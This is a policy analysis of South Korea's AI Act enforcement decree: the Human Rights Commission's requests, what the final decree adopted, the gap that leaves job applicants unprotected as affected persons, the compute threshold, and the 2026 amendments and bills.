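The Commission announced its third opinion on Sunday 21 December 2025, one day before the comment period on the draft Enforcement Decree ended. In the opinion's title, the Commission called for improvements to the decree to protect human dignity and other human rights. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the Ministry announced on Wednesday 24 December that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The Ministry may have seen the opinion before the public did, since the Commission's 2023 opinion was dated three days before its announcement. Even so, the Ministry left itself little time to consider the requests.

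The government had the power to adopt many of the Commission's recommendations without a vote in the National Assembly. The Act lets the Enforcement Decree add to the list of high-impact areas, set the amount of training computation that triggers the safety duties, and specify the content of impact assessments.

### What the Commission asked for

Eight days after the announcement, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and digital rights groups summarised the requests under eight headings in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). The coalition supported all eight and may have worded some more strongly than the Commission did.

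The Commission complained that the draft did not specify the areas of high-impact AI, although the Act had left this to the decree. It wanted the list to include, at a minimum, systems that other countries prohibit as a threat to human dignity. It gave the example of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, where software infers a person's mood or attention from signals such as facial expression or voice. This demand was milder than a ban, since a call centre could still have monitored its staff with such software, but the supplier would have had to manage the risks, provide for human oversight and keep records.

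The Commission also wanted a narrower exemption for defence and national security. The Act exempts AI that serves only those purposes, and the draft decree let the director of the National Intelligence Service, the defence minister and the head of the national police decide which systems qualified. The Commission objected that this gave them too much discretion in a field where the gravest rights violations can occur, including violations of the right to life. It asked that the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that steers AI policy, deliberate on these decisions.

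The power given to the police is the hardest part of the draft to defend. Biometric analysis for criminal investigation is on the Act's high-impact list, yet a police chief could take a face-recognition system outside the Act altogether by classing it as national security AI. The word "solely" in the exemption should exclude a system that also handles ordinary crime, but the head of the force using the system would decide whether it met that test.

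Several requests would make it easier to check what operators had done. The Commission wanted operators to keep their documents for ten years instead of five and to have a firm duty to cooperate, where the draft required only efforts to cooperate. It also wanted impact assessments to verify a system's intended purpose, and operators to repeat them before any significant change in function. For example, an assessment of software that ranks job applicants would be of little use once the maker had adapted the software to choose staff for dismissal. The Commission also asked for public bodies to have a legal basis for requesting the documents behind an assessment.

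The Commission asked the government to delete the draft's exceptions to the Ministry's fact-finding investigations, both to protect rights and because the Act had not authorised any exceptions. It also asked for human rights experts to sit on the National AI Strategy Committee, in balance with experts from industry and technology, and to take part in impact assessments and in writing the guidelines.

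The Commission's two remaining requests were to include affected persons, such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants, in the duties of high-impact operators, and to lower the threshold for the safety duties from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

### What the decree contains

The government issued the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. Verdicts marked "probably" in the table are based on the Ministry's 24 December announcement that it would make no major changes.

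| Request | The decree in force since 22 January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Specify high-impact areas, including emotion recognition at work and school | The Ministry's guideline on high-impact AI details thirteen groups of uses. Emotion recognition is not among them. | Not adopted |
| Protect affected persons through operators' duties | The duties still protect users. A guideline recommends considering affected persons. | Not adopted in the decree |
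| Narrow the defence and security exemption | No major change to the draft | Probably not adopted |
| Lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ | Article 24(1) sets it at 10²⁶, with two further conditions. | Not adopted |
| Keep documents for ten years and make cooperation binding | Operators keep documents for five years, as in the draft. | Ten years not adopted; binding cooperation probably not |
| Widen impact assessment | No major change to the draft | Probably not adopted |
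| Delete the exceptions to investigations | No major change to the draft | Probably not adopted |
| Include human rights experts | No major change to the draft | Probably not adopted |

Park attributes no provision of the decree to the Commission's opinion, but reports that the chair of the Assembly's science and ICT committee directed the Ministry to tighten the labelling rule. Under Article 23, a company that marks AI output with a machine-readable code must therefore also give at least one visible or audible notice. Article 27(5) addresses a common complaint about overlapping rules by exempting digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector.

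### The Ministry's reasons and industry's complaint

Since September, the Ministry had presented the decree as "minimum necessary regulation", in Asia Business Daily's words. It defended the high-impact rules as preparation for future risks and argued that few systems would currently qualify, apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which need no human ready to take over. The Ministry also faced calls to suspend the duties, which it rejected again in December.

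Industry groups considered the same draft too burdensome. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, objected to the transparency duties, the process for deciding what counts as high-impact and the impact assessment requirements (CCIA (2025)). The Business Software Alliance had asked in October for an exemption from labelling for minor modifications and for clearer limits on the Ministry's investigations, and it restated its position on 22 December, the day after the Commission's announcement. ITIF, a Washington think tank, wanted the Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system to those that "create novel governance challenges".

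Both sides complained about the draft, but some of their complaints had the same cause, so the criticism does not necessarily mean the draft was a fair compromise. The Alliance asked the Ministry to clarify which responsibilities fell on developers and which on companies that use AI, and the Ministry's answer also leaves job applicants without protection.

### Why the job applicant is left out

Park explains the problem with a hiring example. A developer makes software that assesses job applicants. A reseller sells it, unmodified, to a company that uses it on an applicant.

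Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect the applicant. The reseller has lighter duties, such as checking for the mark that shows the product meets EU rules. The Korean Act does not separate these roles. It recognises "development" operators, who develop and provide AI, and "use" operators, who provide products or services using a developer's AI. The Ministry's guideline emphasises the word "provide". On this reading, a hiring company is a user rather than an operator, because it receives the software and does not provide AI to anyone, even though the term "use" operator seemed to describe it.

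The duties then fall as follows:

- **The developer** is both a development and a use operator and has the high-impact duties.
- **The reseller** is a use operator and has high-impact duties too.
- **The hiring company** has no duties. It is the user that the other two must protect.
- **The applicant** is an affected person, to whom nobody owes notice under Article 31 or a protection plan under Article 34.

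The developer must therefore tell the company that the software uses AI, which the company already knows because it bought the software for that reason. The company does not have to tell the applicant. In the interview with Kim, Chang Yeo-kyung described this exemption for hospitals and companies that use AI directly as the Act's biggest problem.

The impact assessment in Article 35 does cover applicants, but the Ministry assigns it to use operators, which here are the developer and the reseller. Neither meets the applicants or controls what the company does with the scores, so Park expects them to carry out "imaginary assessments" of uses they have to guess at. The guideline on high-impact AI narrows the protection further by covering only fully automated hiring. If a manager approves each decision, the software may not count as high-impact, and the developer and reseller then have no high-impact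 duties, even to the company.

The Ministry adopted this reading because it feared burdening every industry that uses AI. The concern is partly valid, since a small firm that buys recruitment software cannot describe the data the developer used to train it. But only the firm can tell applicants that it uses the software and have someone review the rejections. The Ministry's concern is therefore a good reason to divide the duties by role, as the European law does, but not to exempt the hiring company from all of them.

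The arrangement also hurts start-ups. Park points out that resellers are often small, and that they must now meet duties designed for the stage when AI is in use, for the benefit of customers with more bargaining power. A company that buys faulty software can already rely on its contract, while the applicant has no contract with anyone in the chain.

The decree may not have been able to fix this. Article 34 requires plans to protect "users", and a decree that extended those plans to applicants might have gone beyond what the Act authorised. The Commission had raised the same objection to the exceptions for investigations. Article 34 also covers further safety measures that the National AI Strategy Committee decides on, which would have been a safer route, but the Ministry used guidelines instead. Where the user is not the person the AI affects, the Ministry's guideline advises operators to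 design their protection plans with affected persons in mind and to take account of those people's opinions every three or six months. Operators can ignore this advice, and Park objects that it has no basis in the statute.

A court could still decide that the hiring company is an operator, because the guidelines do not bind judges. Park thinks both the wording and the purpose of the Act support this reading. The Federation of Korean Industries' October complaint about internal AI suggests that companies also worry about being treated as operators, even though the guidelines exclude those that only use AI internally.

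### The compute threshold

Article 32 requires risk assessment and accident monitoring for the largest AI systems, and the decree sets the size threshold, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. The Commission objected that no system in Korea had reached the draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the duty would have applied to none of them. It proposed 10²⁵, a tenth of that figure, which is also the level above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

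Park (2026) agrees that no Korean model reached 10²⁶ operations and names a few American ones that probably did. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. Even these models would not qualify on computation alone, because Article 24(1) also requires a system to use state-of-the-art technology and to pose a level of risk that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A developer can estimate how much computation it used, but whether its technology is state of the art is a matter of opinion, so a developer that wants to avoid the duties can dispute it.

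There are two reasons for setting the figure high. The provision follows the international declarations from Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 and borrows from a Californian bill on frontier models, so the drafters had only the most advanced developers in mind. The decree also applies to AI systems of every kind, whereas the Californian law that succeeded the bill covers only general-purpose models. A lower figure could therefore have included specialised systems that pose few of the dangers that worried the drafters, although the condition about risk would have excluded many of them.

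Both figures are open to Park's own criticism that a count of training operations misses the computation newer models perform while answering, which gives them much of their ability. A bill that Kim Sung-won and nine others introduced on 3 August 2026 would instead, according to Ahn, let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This might cover dangerous models of any size, but the bill is about security and cyberattacks, while the Commission was also concerned with rights.

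### Amendments and bills in 2026

The Assembly passed its first amendment of the Act on 30 December 2025, nine days after the Commission's announcement, and parts of the amendment took effect at the same time as the Act. The amendment introduced a category of "AI-vulnerable groups", people who have difficulty using AI products and services, and guaranteed them a say in policy. In May 2026 the Ministry published a draft amendment of the decree that defined these groups more broadly. Shin & Kim's note on the draft lists women returning to work after a career break, job seekers, employees of smaller firms outside the capital region, and people in farming and fishing. The government amended the decree on 20 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

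The Ministry's draft included job seekers because the Ministry was worried that they could not afford powerful AI services, whereas the Commission was worried that employers' AI would reject them unfairly. Article 35 is relevant to both concerns because it now requires impact assessments to reflect the characteristics of AI-vulnerable groups. This gives anyone assessing recruitment software a reason to consider the people it screens, although an operator might not carry out an assessment.

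A separate law, the Act on Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration, dated 27 February 2026, may do more. Park notes that it will require public bodies that use AI to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027. The assessments will be mandatory, rather than something bodies must only make an effort to do, and the duty falls on the body that makes the decisions. The law will not help people turned down by a private employer or a bank.

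The national AI action plan of February 2026 is the official document closest to the Commission's view on affected persons. It bears the names of the National AI Strategy Committee and the Ministry. Item 34 states that the Act's regulatory provisions and the proposed rules "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It instructs the Ministry to seek amendments that would protect the "affected person" instead of the "user" and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and companies that use AI.

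The Commission had asked for the first of these changes, but Park traces the item to a draft by a group of legal scholars that Park chaired. The computer scientist Alice Oh, who led one of the committee's divisions, helped shape it. The committee already had a draft of the whole plan in November 2025, before the Commission announced its opinion.

Item 34 also conflicts with some of the Commission's other requests. It would simplify record-keeping and lighten the burdens on use operators, whereas the Commission wanted records kept for twice as long. Park would at first require only public bodies to assess impact. If the Assembly followed this advice, the Act would recognize affected persons but require less of the companies whose AI affects them. The Ministry has set up a task force on the amendments, but Park is unsure how much of the item will reach a bill.

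Some lawmakers have also proposed stricter rules. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten others would extend the definition of high-impact AI to systems that strongly influence how companies place workers, assign tasks or manage staff. It also covers people who supply labour without being employees. The bill would meet part of the Commission's request on emotion recognition, because software that scores a worker's mood could qualify if managers used the scores in such decisions. It would not cover schools. The non-discrimination bill of 20 July concerns another request, which the Commission made in 2023. Of the nine bills that Ahn counted in early August, seven had gone to the science and ICT committee and two were still open for public comment.

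Park Jun-ho (2026), in *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진*, reports that the broadcasting and communications regulator intends to propose its own law giving users of online AI services the right to refuse AI and to demand an explanation. Civil society groups have long wanted these rights. But the rights would again belong to "users", and unless the law defines that word more broadly than the Act does, the applicant in Park's example would have no claim against the hiring company.

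Better rules would also need enough staff to apply them. The National Information Society Agency advises operators on high-impact AI, supports impact assessments and is supposed to build an inspection system. At a parliamentary audit on 15 October 2026, the lawmaker Kim Sun-min revealed that all eight employees assigned to this work also had other duties. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*, adds that the agency's plan put the share of high-impact work at about 30 per cent. If that means 30 per cent of each person's time, the eight are equivalent to fewer than three full-time staff. The agency's president admitted that staffing had been inadequate and promised to consider hiring more people.

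On 6 November the standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, Ha Jung-woo, announced that the committee would set a direction for all ministries to follow when they write or revise their own laws, with the Act at the centre (Cho Byeo-ri). Ha promised companies predictability and citizens reassurance. If ministries copy the Act's categories before the Assembly amends them, the gap that leaves out the job applicant could spread to the laws on finance, medicine and employment.
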